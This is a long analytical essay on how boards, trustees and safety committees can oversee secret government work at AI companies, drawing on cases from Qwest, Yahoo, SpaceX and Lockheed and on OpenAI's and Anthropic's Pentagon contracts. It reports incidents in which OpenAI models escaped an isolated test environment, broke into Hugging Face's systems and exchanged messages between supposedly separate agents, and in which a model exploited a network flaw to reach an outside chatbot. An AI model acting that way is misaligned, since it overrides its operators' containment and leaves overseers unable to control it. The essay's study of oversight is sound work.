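Secrecy may also have weakened a legal check. Before a Qwest executive could adopt a fixed plan for selling stock, the general counsel, Drake Tempest, had to determine that the executive had no important nonpublic information. Tempest approved two such plans for Nacchio in 2001. If Tempest did not know about the expected contracts, he approved the plans without the facts that Nacchio later called crucial.

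Judge Edward Nottingham ruled that Nacchio would have to testify to raise the argument before the jury, and Nacchio did not present it. On appeal, McConnell (2008) held in *United States v. Nacchio* that the classified evidence would not have helped Nacchio even if it had shown everything he said it would. Insiders who have important information they can't disclose must not trade. Someone who weighs secret good news against secret bad news and then sells has, in McConnell's words, "violated the law in two respects, not none". Prosecutors had taken much the same position before the trial, according to CFO's *Prosecutors Dismiss Nacchio's Defense* (2006).

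McConnell's panel nevertheless ordered a new trial because Nottingham had excluded an expert witness. The full appeals court disagreed about the witness and affirmed the conviction in February 2009. JURIST's *Tenth Circuit rules ex-Qwest CEO Nacchio improperly sentenced* (2009) reports that Nacchio went to prison that April. The court later ordered a new sentence that better reflected his gain from the crime.

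Under the ruling, a cleared director or executive at any listed company who learns in a secure room that a custom model has failed cannot sell stock. Secrecy also prevents them from telling colleagues why. Since even a sudden refusal to trade might reveal something, a company would do better to have cleared directors sell only under fixed plans adopted before they learned anything secret.

The court only assumed Nacchio's story for the sake of argument, so the ruling does not show that it was true. The other half of the story is even harder to check. Nacchio's lawyers wanted to argue that Qwest lost a National Security Agency contract after refusing a request he thought illegal. His attorney said the government had asked for customers' phone records without a warrant, according to CBS News' *Was Qwest Punished For Not Spying?*. Nottingham did not allow this argument either. *Govt. Account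 Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations* (Henson, 2007) reports that documents unsealed less than two weeks later disputed it.

In a separate civil fraud case, Nacchio and other former Qwest officials sought evidence about the contracts. Michael McConnell, the director of national intelligence (not the judge of the same name), objected that the evidence was a state secret, according to Fierce Network's *Feds fight Nacchio info request*.

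A board should know how its company responds to a government request that the chief executive thinks is illegal. It is unclear how much Qwest's other directors knew, although Anschutz, a director himself, presumably knew something about the meeting at his ranch. Nearly everything public about the secret contracts comes from a defendant trying to avoid prison or from a government defending itself against an accusation, and the censored passages in the filings cover the most important facts.

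### Yahoo's security team finds an intruder

Yahoo's email scanning is the closest precedent for an AI company hiding a secret project from its safety team. In October 2016 Reuters reported that a classified order had led Yahoo to build a program in 2015 that searched all its customers' incoming email for a set of characters American intelligence officials wanted to find. Reuters cited three former employees and a fourth person who knew about the events, all unnamed.

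According to these sources, chief executive Marissa Mayer and general counsel Ron Bell had the company's email engineers write the program and did not involve the security team. The security team found the program within weeks, in May 2015, and at first thought hackers had broken in. When Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer, learned that Mayer had approved the program, he resigned. Stamos reportedly told his staff that the company had left him out of a decision that harmed users' security, and that a programming flaw could have given hackers access to the stored emails. He moved to Facebook in June 2015 and did not publicly give this as his reason for leaving.

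If the report is accurate, leaving out the security team made the program more dangerous. The intelligence agency had a reason to hide what it was looking for, but experts can check whether a program stores email safely without knowing the target. Yahoo might have been able to ask Stamos or one trusted deputy to review the code with the search terms removed. Nothing public shows that the order forbade this, or that anyone at Yahoo asked the government for permission. AI companies could arrange similar reviews, because a researcher can often test whether a model follows its safeguards without learning which operation an agency wants it for.

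Yahoo first responded that it was a law-abiding company and complied with American law. The next day it called the article misleading, said that it interpreted government requests narrowly, and said that the scanning Reuters described "does not exist on our systems". The present tense left open whether the scanning had existed in 2015. Yahoo needed the government's help to defend itself, and later that month Bell wrote to James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, asking the government to confirm whether it had issued such an order and, if so, to declassify it.

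The New York Times published a milder account a day after Reuters. Its sources said that a secret court had ordered Yahoo to look for a digital signature linked to a foreign terrorist organization, and that Yahoo had adapted an existing system that checked email for spam, malware and images of child abuse. They also said that the collection had stopped. The public still can't tell whether this account is more accurate than Reuters' description of a specially built program that looked like a break-in. The claim that Mayer and Bell bypassed the security team is plausible and specific, but it comes from unnamed people, some of whom may have lost an argument inside the company.

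Yahoo's security team had no veto, but its broad access to the company's systems let it discover a program that nobody had told it about. An AI safety team could sometimes discover a secret project the same way. A secret training run on the company's own computers would use a lot of chips and electricity, and a colleague with access to the usage records might ask what it was for. The team would have no such chance if the work took place on a government network or in a separate secure building.

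Staff who accidentally find a secret project and mistake it for an intrusion will naturally investigate, copy files and tell colleagues, and so might unknowingly spread classified information. Companies, and even the agencies they work for, therefore have a practical reason to want at least one cleared person on the safety team who can receive such reports and tell the others to stop looking.

Stamos's other option was to resign, which he did. Yahoo lost a respected security chief, but users and, as far as anyone knows, shareholders did not learn from his departure what had happened. The public found out more than a year later, and only because people who had known about the program talked to a reporter.

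### Elon Musk and SpaceX's secret programs

A company's chief executive can also lack access to its secret work. In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Elon Musk, the founder, chief executive and controlling shareholder of SpaceX, held a Top Secret clearance but lacked access to some of the company's most sensitive government programs. SpaceX launches spy satellites for the United States, and Musk reportedly could not learn what some of its rockets were carrying. According to the Journal, the company's lawyers had advised executives against seeking higher access for Musk because he would have to answer questions about drug use and contacts with foreign officials.

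The New York Times reported the same week that the Air Force had denied Musk a high level of access because of security concerns. Both accounts could be true, since SpaceX could have decided against one application after another failed, but they leave it unclear whether the company or the government made the decision that limited Musk's access. Musk responded on X that he had held a Top Secret clearance for years and had other clearances that were themselves classified. Both newspapers relied largely on unnamed sources. Musk's access may also have changed since he took a role in the Trump administration in January 2025.

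The Pentagon's rules allow this, since even a chief executive needs separate approval for each compartmented program. SpaceX kept winning secret contracts, so the government was evidently willing to rely on others at the company to manage them.

Musk could not judge a program he was not allowed to see, though he kept nearly all his other powers over the company. He could set its budget, hire and fire its executives, decide which rockets to build, and presumably refuse to launch for the military at all. Even a founder with most of the votes can be in this position, so an AI company's trustees should not expect their authority over the company to give them access to a secret program.

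One could see this as a success for the security system, which made no exception for a rich and powerful man. But it also left some employees knowing more than their chief executive about certain projects and legally unable to tell him. The gap may have made little practical difference at SpaceX, because its president, Gwynne Shotwell, has run daily operations for many years. At a small AI company where one founder makes most safety decisions, a similar gap could leave nobody with both the knowledge and the authority to stop a project.

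### Lockheed Martin's losses under a cleared committee

Lockheed Martin lost nearly $3 billion on classified programs in 18 months, despite having a committee of directors with security clearances. In January 2025 the company reported $2.0 billion of losses on classified programs for 2024, including $1.7 billion in the last quarter. Most of that was on a program in its missiles division. In July 2025 it reported another $950 million loss on a classified program in its aeronautics division.

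Lockheed had reported a $225 million loss on a classified aeronautics program in 2021, and in January 2024 it warned investors that losses on the missile program could reach about $1 billion over several years. The committee's members therefore had good reason to ask questions well before the largest losses. There is no public account of whether they asked or what managers told them, and that information may be secret. They may have known early but been unable to do much because the company had already agreed to fixed prices, or they may equally have relied on managers' estimates that turned out to be far too optimistic, as senior officials did with the A-12.

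Lockheed's share price fell by about 11% on the day of the July announcement. Within a week, an investor had filed a proposed class action against the company and some of its executives in federal court in New York. The complaint alleges that Lockheed lacked effective controls for reviewing the requirements, technical difficulty and risks of its programs, and so misled investors about its ability to deliver on its contracts. Large losses do not prove these allegations, and the state secrets privilege could bar the use in court of the documents that would show who knew what.

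Secrecy may not have caused the losses. In the same July announcement, Lockheed reported a $570 million loss on a Canadian military helicopter program that is not secret. Boeing has lost billions of dollars on its Air Force refueling tanker, whose problems have been publicly reported for years. The common factor is the fixed-price contract for difficult new technology, which also helped ruin the A-12. Showing that classification made the losses worse would require comparing many secret and open programs of similar difficulty, and the companies don't publish the data for that.

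The losses show how little outsiders can learn even when a secret program goes badly wrong. Investors knew the amount and the division, but not what the aeronautics program was building or why it cost so much. They learned that much only because accounting rules normally require a company to report a large expected loss. A secret AI model that behaved dangerously without losing money would not appear in the accounts, so a board that wanted to hear about it would have to create its own reporting requirement.

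## What the AI companies' governance documents give their overseers

OpenAI and Anthropic have given outsiders explicit powers over safety that the defense contractors' committees lack. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can stop the release of a model, and Anthropic's trustees can replace most of its board. Using these powers doesn't require a security clearance, but they are useless if nobody tells the committee or the trustees that a secret project has gone wrong. The companies' published rules on reporting barely mention classified work.

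### OpenAI's safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation kept control of OpenAI's business when the business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change in return for commitments. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation can appoint the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. The corporation needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, amend its governance guidelines or sell material assets, but not to sign a classified contract.

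The Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, oversees how the Foundation and the companies it controls develop and deploy models. It can order measures to reduce a risk and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also calls for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. On these questions, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so they could not use revenue to justify an unsafe Pentagon deployment.

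Neither the memorandum nor the list of commitments in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) exempts classified work. Both refer to model deployment in general. A model running on a military network is deployed in the ordinary sense of the word, so the committee's powers should extend to it.

OpenAI would also find it hard to add an exemption quietly. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, and the attorney general must promptly receive the approval contract and any material amendments. If the government insisted that the Foundation sign the broad exclusion text and give up its say over classified contracts, the committee would lose part of its authority, so the Foundation would apparently have to give notice first. The attorney general might learn nothing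 about the contracts but would know that the committee no longer oversaw them.

The committee's rights to information are weaker than its power to stop a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, can attend every meeting of the corporation's board and its committees. He also receives the information directors regularly get and anything else they are given about AI safety and security. But if managers don't tell the directors about a compartmented project, Kolter has no right under this clause to hear about it.

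The Foundation is also entitled to the access to the corporation's employees, research and models that it reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement between the two. Federal secrecy law would override this right for classified material. Kolter could still use it to question employees about the unclassified side of a government project, such as how many safety researchers have access.

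The attorneys general kept Kolter off the corporation's board so that the committee's chair would have no duties to stockholders. But the chair sits on the board of the Foundation, which probably counts as the corporation's parent under the federal rules, since only it can appoint the corporation's directors. Security officials usually exclude parent organizations from secret work, so this arrangement may make it harder for the chair to see that work. The committee's other members have a better chance because they can sit on both boards.

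Paul Nakasone is the member most likely to have held the necessary clearances. He is a retired Army general who ran the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command until early 2024. When the committee became independent that year, OpenAI named him as a member along with Kolter, Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo and Sony's former general counsel Nicole Seligman. The committee still had four members in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

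Nakasone's career does not prove he has a clearance now, and OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether any committee member has one. If he alone gained access to a secret program, he could not show its test results to Kolter, who is better qualified to judge them. The committee would depend on a former intelligence chief to interpret them instead.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He reported no resistance. This is better evidence than a charter, especially because the testimony was sworn and is cited by critics, but nothing public connects these delays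 with government work.

The coalition has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. It also points out that the contract that gives the committee its approval right is unpublished, and that there is no public sign that the committee has dedicated staff. The members all serve part-time, and even if the government cleared every one of them, they would struggle to follow a technical project in a secure facility without cleared staff of their own.

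An unclassified failure in July 2026 raises further doubt about what reaches the committee. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI took a week to realize its models were responsible. In May, some staff had noticed that supposedly separate agents were exchanging messages, but they did not understand the significance. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier problems. If nobody did, secrecy law was not the reason, and managers would have an additional reason to say nothing if a project were classified.

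### Whether a custom government model must pass OpenAI's reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a review before the model can move to the next stage. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives a detailed account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

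OpenAI's leadership normally makes the first decision, and the committee supervises it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's April 2025 policy on severe risks, the advisory group recommends safeguards and leadership accepts or rejects them. To intervene in a secret deployment, the committee would need to know what the advisory group recommended, or that the group never looked at the model.

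A custom model for the Pentagon probably ought to go through the final review, because the company would be delivering it to an outside customer. The Japanese account mentions no exception for governments, although a news summary could easily omit one. But it describes external deployment as providing a model widely to people and organizations, and a secret model might go to a single office. OpenAI could reasonably argue that this is a different kind of release with its own procedure.

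OpenAI could also treat the custom model as a variant of one that had already passed review. This seems the most likely way for a government model to avoid a full review without anyone openly breaking a rule. For example, the Pentagon wanted a tool with minimal refusal rates. That tool might be no more capable than the public model, so new capability tests could show no change even though a major safeguard was missing.

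OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, gives this argument limited support. OpenAI promises to update its safety report on a model if further training materially changes the model's capabilities or if a new use materially increases the risk. But the promise covers only models subject to the European Union's AI Act, which does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so it would probably not cover a model built solely for the Pentagon.

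The framework as a whole applies mainly to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It neither includes nor exempts classified contracts, and it mentions classified information only to explain that researchers cannot fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting. OpenAI must present material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and publish them with reasons within 30 days. This requirement should make a new exemption for secret work public, but it would not reveal an unwritten practice of leaving such work out.

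*Not For Private Gain* describes this framework as a weaker version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which also covers models used only inside the company and assigns the advisory group specific duties. OpenAI presents the two as complementary. Their legal force matters for secret work: breaking the newer framework can lead to penalties under California law, while the Preparedness Framework is largely a voluntary promise. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year.

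Even if a custom model passes, many of the safeguards that justified approving it may not work on a classified network. After a public release, OpenAI relies partly on automated filters and on investigators who look for misuse across many accounts, but investigators without clearances could not read the government's records. OpenAI can stop a model's output in its own research systems within 35 seconds of an order, but an agency running the model on its own computers might control the off switch.

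An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows why this access matters. A research model used a flaw in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. It still took two and a half hours to stop the job. If this had happened on a government network, OpenAI's safety team might have had to wait for the agency to notice the behavior and decide what it could tell them.

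Before OpenAI delivers a classified model, the committee should therefore settle who will monitor it and who can shut it down. After delivery, the committee could perhaps order the company to withdraw the model as a safety measure, but the company might need the government's help to do so.

OpenAI gives approved cyber defenders and life scientists access to stronger capabilities than the public gets, and it counts the vetting as a safeguard. It might argue that the Pentagon is a carefully vetted customer too. Vetting makes sense as a safeguard when the main fear is a criminal or terrorist user, but it is less reassuring when the model itself misbehaves or when overseers worry about what the government plans to do with the model.

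### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, describes how the company's trustees and founders share power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Neither the Trust's stock nor this share carries any right to profits.

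The trustees can change who runs Anthropic, but they cannot order it to withdraw a model. If they objected to a secret project, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected or replace them, which could take longer than the decision they wanted to influence. Dismissing directors over a project that the trustees were not allowed to know about would also be awkward, since the replacements might not be allowed to know about it either.

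Stockholders can also overrule the Trust. When Anthropic first described the Trust in 2023, it said that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company called the Trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes. The required majorities were to rise as the Trust gained power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. Employees other than the founders receive their own class of stock, which votes only on limited matters.

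In an open dispute, employees' support could protect Anthropic's trustees, because many people join the company for its safety mission. That protection would be weaker in a dispute over classified work. The founders could seek employees' support by saying that the trustees were endangering an important government contract, and neither side could lawfully explain what the contract involved.

The founders are also more likely than the directors chosen by the trustees to have access to secret government projects. Daniela Amodei chairs the board and is Anthropic's president, and Dario Amodei is its chief executive. If Anthropic has a facility clearance, they are the two board members who would normally need security clearances. They are also managers whom the Trust's directors are supposed to supervise.

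The founders' holding company might count as Anthropic's parent because it has a bare majority of the general votes, although it cannot elect most of the board. Security officials could exclude it from access to classified information in the usual way, but this would keep little from founders who already held their own clearances.

It is less clear what information the trustees can demand than what powers they have. In 2023, their stock entitled them to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Those might include a decision to make military work a main source of revenue, but probably not a single classified contract, however dangerous the model involved.

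Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, has been a more regular source of information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined version 2.2, from May 2025, under which the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model could proceed. They shared their decisions with the board and the Trust, along with reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. The Trust was to receive this material before deployment.

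If that rule covered a custom government model, trustees who knew the model existed could notice that a report was missing, even if they could not read such reports. Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3 in February 2026 and dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if safety measures fell short. The older rules are evidence of what Anthropic once thought its trustees should see, but they may not match what trustees receive now.

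The 2025 version also allowed some users to receive models with reduced safeguards if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent assurance. A government agency could be such a user. Since 2024, Anthropic has separately given selected agencies exceptions to its ordinary usage rules, for example to analyze foreign intelligence. These exceptions change what an agency may do with a model but do not by themselves exempt the model from safety testing. Someone checking a government deployment would need to ask about both reduced safeguards and usage exceptions.

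Richard Fontaine, whom Anthropic appointed as a trustee in June 2025, has the most obvious national security background. He was then chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, and had worked at the State Department, at the National Security Council and for Senator John McCain. He would probably know which questions to ask about military work. As with Nakasone, his earlier jobs do not show that he has a clearance today, and Anthropic does not appear to have announced one.

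A trustee could also hold a clearance through another employer and still learn nothing about any secret project at Anthropic. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, was one of the first trustees and left the Trust in 2023. He presumably needed a clearance for his job at RAND, but that job would have given him a need to know only about RAND's projects.

### How the companies' safety frameworks compare

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas, adapting the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and gave vague wording such as "may consider" a lower score than a firm promise. One researcher initially scored the governance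 criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

One criterion is whether a board-level committee oversees risk. Only OpenAI, the South Korean company Naver and Anthropic scored above 10%. Counting Anthropic as having board-level risk oversight is a little generous, because it had no designated risk committee and got only 25% for involving its full board. A separate criterion covers oversight bodies beyond the board.

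| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Board risk committee | Oversight body beyond the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 90% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% or less | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 90% | 0% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 10% or less | 0% |

Naver's framework scores well for clearly giving final decisions to the board or a risk committee, but it is among the weakest overall. A board or committee with that authority can still end up deciding on a risk that nobody has measured properly.

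OpenAI scored 0% for an additional oversight body even though a nonprofit controls the company. The study counted only safety frameworks, and OpenAI's dated from before the restructuring, so the October 2025 memorandum with California did not affect the score. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without the safety document that its framework led people to expect.

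These scores measure written commitments, so they cannot show whether any director has received a report on a classified model. Low scores are still informative, because a company that has not publicly said which directors review ordinary safety risks has given even less reason to believe that anyone reviews the risks of secret projects.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without identifying them, so an outsider could not tell from it who may demand information or stop a model. The company aimed to inform government authorities if a model reached a critical capability and posed a material risk to public safety. That would help little with a secret Pentagon project, because the government would already know about the model and the company's directors might not. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose board must also oversee a very large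 search, advertising and cloud business.

xAI, now SpaceXAI, offered even less to a board. Stelling and colleagues gave its framework 0% for reporting risks to senior management and directors. The company said it might temporarily shut down a system that posed serious and unjustifiable risks, but each step was discretionary. Its August 2025 revision also replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it might show them unredacted documents.

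The framework scored higher, at 75%, on protecting employees who speak up. It promised whistleblower protection to staff who reported violations, including those who warned government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. This could matter for classified work, because an employee may be able to take a secret concern to an official with the right clearance when no one senior in the company is cleared to hear it. Elon Musk, SpaceXAI's owner, could be among those not cleared, as reportedly happened at SpaceX.

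## What contracts and court records show about classified AI work

The AI companies' governance documents contain little about secret work, but their contracts and lawsuits show some of what happens after a model reaches the Pentagon. None of this evidence is neutral, because the government redacted much of the contracts, OpenAI chose which clauses to publish, and the witnesses in court were each trying to help one side win.

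### The 2025 agreements and the move to classified networks

The news site The Intercept sued for records and obtained more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to Biddle, under all four agreements the companies could receive datasets for testing models on military tasks, and briefings on missions, threats and the Pentagon's plans for AI. In return, they would brief officials on how their models performed and where the technology was heading.

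The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their upcoming models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that this lets companies judge their own products. But the forecasts could help a board, because directors could ask for the company's unclassified risk analysis of a model before managers turn it into a classified briefing.

Trustees or a nonprofit parent would have trouble finding such deals on their own. The Pentagon used a contract called an "other transaction agreement," which falls outside the normal federal purchasing rules. Jack Poulson, who writes a newsletter about military contracts, notes that these agreements are exempt from disclosure on the government's public spending website.

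Later versions of the contracts added new items for the companies to deliver. The government blacked out the descriptions of these items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Corporate confidentiality justifies withholding a contract from competitors and the public, but not from the company's own directors, so even a director without a security clearance could probably read more of the contract than The Intercept could.

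Government agencies were using Anthropic's models for national security work before these agreements. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through other companies' platforms.

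In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic accepted most of what the Pentagon wanted but insisted on prohibiting lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to drop the two restrictions, and it refused on February 26. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on February 27. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle to the list and reports that the deals cover "lawful operational use".

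A clause that allows any lawful use leaves a safety committee little to enforce after the company signs, since the Pentagon's lawyers will normally decide what is lawful. The committee's best chance to set limits is during the negotiations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described its Pentagon deal as "definitely rushed", so the company's safety committee may have had little time to do this.

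### What OpenAI's cleared researchers can see and do

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a blog post published the day after the signing, lists three uses that the company forbids: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI also runs what it calls a safety stack, which includes classifiers that detect forbidden requests. Engineers with clearances help the military use the models, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop".

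OpenAI says this arrangement lets it verify independently that the Pentagon respects the limits. To do that, someone at the company would need to see records of how the military uses the models. But OpenAI does not say whether its researchers can see users' requests, only the classifiers' alerts, or only totals.

Each of these kinds of access would let a researcher judge different things. Suppose an analyst asks a model to match a list of phones with location data bought from a broker, and a classifier flags possible surveillance. A researcher who sees only the number of alerts can't tell whether anything is wrong. One who reads the request might learn that the phones are in Ohio. The researcher would also need to know about the mission to tell whether the analyst was lawfully tracking a foreign spy there. If the mission were in a compartment, learning about it would require separate approval.

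A change to the agreement in March made this kind of judgment harder. Under the new text, the Pentagon will not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, which the Pentagon understands to prohibit "deliberate" tracking. A log of requests may not show what the user intended. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), a former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI said the wording would let the department do what it wanted and then call it a mistake.

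It is also unclear whether the researchers can stop a particular use. They can probably adjust filters and raise concerns, but nothing published gives them a veto. OpenAI says it has full discretion over the safety stack and can update its classifiers, so it could presumably block some requests automatically. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", so the Pentagon could complain that a filter was blocking a lawful request, and no published clause settles such a dispute. If the government violates the contract, the only remedy OpenAI mentions is ending it, which is a decision for the company's leaders. The Intercept, citing CNBC, reports that Altman also told employees Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the agreement.

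OpenAI does not say whom the researchers may tell about a problem. Briefly's *Pentagon approves OpenAI safety red lines after dumping Anthropic*, a summary of an Axios report, says they would track how the military uses the technology and advise the government, OpenAI's customer, on risks. Secrecy rules would also let them talk to OpenAI colleagues with the right clearance and a need to know, but OpenAI has not described a way for them to report to its Safety and Security Committee.

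The published parts of the agreement give no role to the board or the committee. A few days after the signing, committee member Paul Nakasone said that lawmakers should think critically about how to monitor military AI use, according to Axios' *"Not a supply chain risk:" Ex-NSA, OpenAI board member*. He reportedly said nothing about the committee doing any of the monitoring. These omissions are weak evidence that the committee has no role, because the government blacked out the contract's entire "System Oversight" section. That section might answer most of these questions, and a committee member could ask OpenAI's managers to see it.

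Little has come out since about how the arrangement works in practice. The contract documents show that OpenAI's engineers can work inside the military's combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. These engineers may learn a lot about how officers use the models, but their job is to help the customer, not to raise objections, which is part of a safety researcher's job. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed how many of its researchers have clearances or whether any of them has questioned how the military uses the models. In September 2026 a spokesperson repeated that the signed agreement contained OpenAI's restrictions, but did not explain how the company enforces them.

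OpenAI has refused to publish the full agreement, so outsiders have to rely on the extracts it selected. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract could settle the doubts. OpenAI says the Pentagon's intelligence agencies can't use its services without a new agreement. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the contract contained any such limit. Rozenshtein filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in the dispute, and Anthropic partly funds a political group that Carson co-founded.

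Even the published extracts would give a committee's lawyer something to check. OpenAI says its protections will stay the same if the government changes its laws or policies. But the clause on autonomous weapons restricts them only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and it gives no date for that policy. The only date in the passage is for a 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites for its testing requirements. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum required the Pentagon to review that directive. If the Pentagon relaxes its rules, it could disagree with OpenAI about what the contract still forbids. The committee could have the company clarify this without seeing any secrets.

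### The clause about refusals

The Intercept's documents include a version of OpenAI's contract, labeled P00003, that requires the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models "designed for national security use cases" with minimal refusal rates. Biddle reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny agreeing to this. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the final contract leaves it out.

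There are reasons to doubt this account. The Intercept asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. In a separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, OpenAI agreed to the contents of an expanded version P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed contract. After The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later said the document was not the final version. The lawyer promised to provide the correct one but gave no date.

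The denials could still be true. Government offices sometimes release the wrong file, and two versions of a contract can share a number while the parties negotiate. OpenAI's denial is also broad, since it says it never agreed to such wording. The Pentagon's spokesperson said only that the phrase was not in any "active" contract, which leaves open whether an earlier one contained it. The Intercept is itself suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT.

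The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses, but they don't prove that OpenAI agreed to build one. The version of the contract signed on February 27 has a section with the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out all of its text. OpenAI says in its blog post that it is not providing models with their "guardrails off", but a model could refuse very little and still have some safety training.

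OpenAI's directors could read the signed contract to find out whether it covers mission models. If it does, they could ask how often those models refuse requests that the public version would refuse, and who approved the difference. The answers might be classified, but the contract's definition of the product probably isn't, since the government released it in the disputed version.

### What Anthropic can see and control after delivery

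The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic produced the best evidence of how little a supplier may know about its own model. After Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth labeled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and both sides then had to make sworn statements about who controls a model on the Pentagon's systems.

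The Pentagon's case rested mainly on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also warned of hidden "backdoors" and said the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

Anthropic's witnesses said the company had almost no access to Claude once the military was using it. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes a court filing by Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, who wrote that Anthropic had never been able to make Claude stop working or otherwise interfere with military operations. According to the district court, the government offered no evidence against this. The government also backed away from its claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other companies' models.

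The court's order describes how the Pentagon receives and uses Anthropic's models. Anthropic gives a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test the model before approving it for use, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. Once the model is in use, Anthropic cannot see users' requests, alter the model, or shut it down. To change the model's behavior, Anthropic must train a new one and wait for the Pentagon to test and install it. Claude Gov has a monitoring program that gives each request a risk score, but the program cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

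Anthropic therefore had no technical means to enforce its ban on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The ban was a contract term, and the company could not check whether the Pentagon complied. Biddle reports that when Bloomberg News asked chief executive Dario Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. If Anthropic had no records of how the military used its tools, even directors with full security clearances could not have learned the answer from the company's files.

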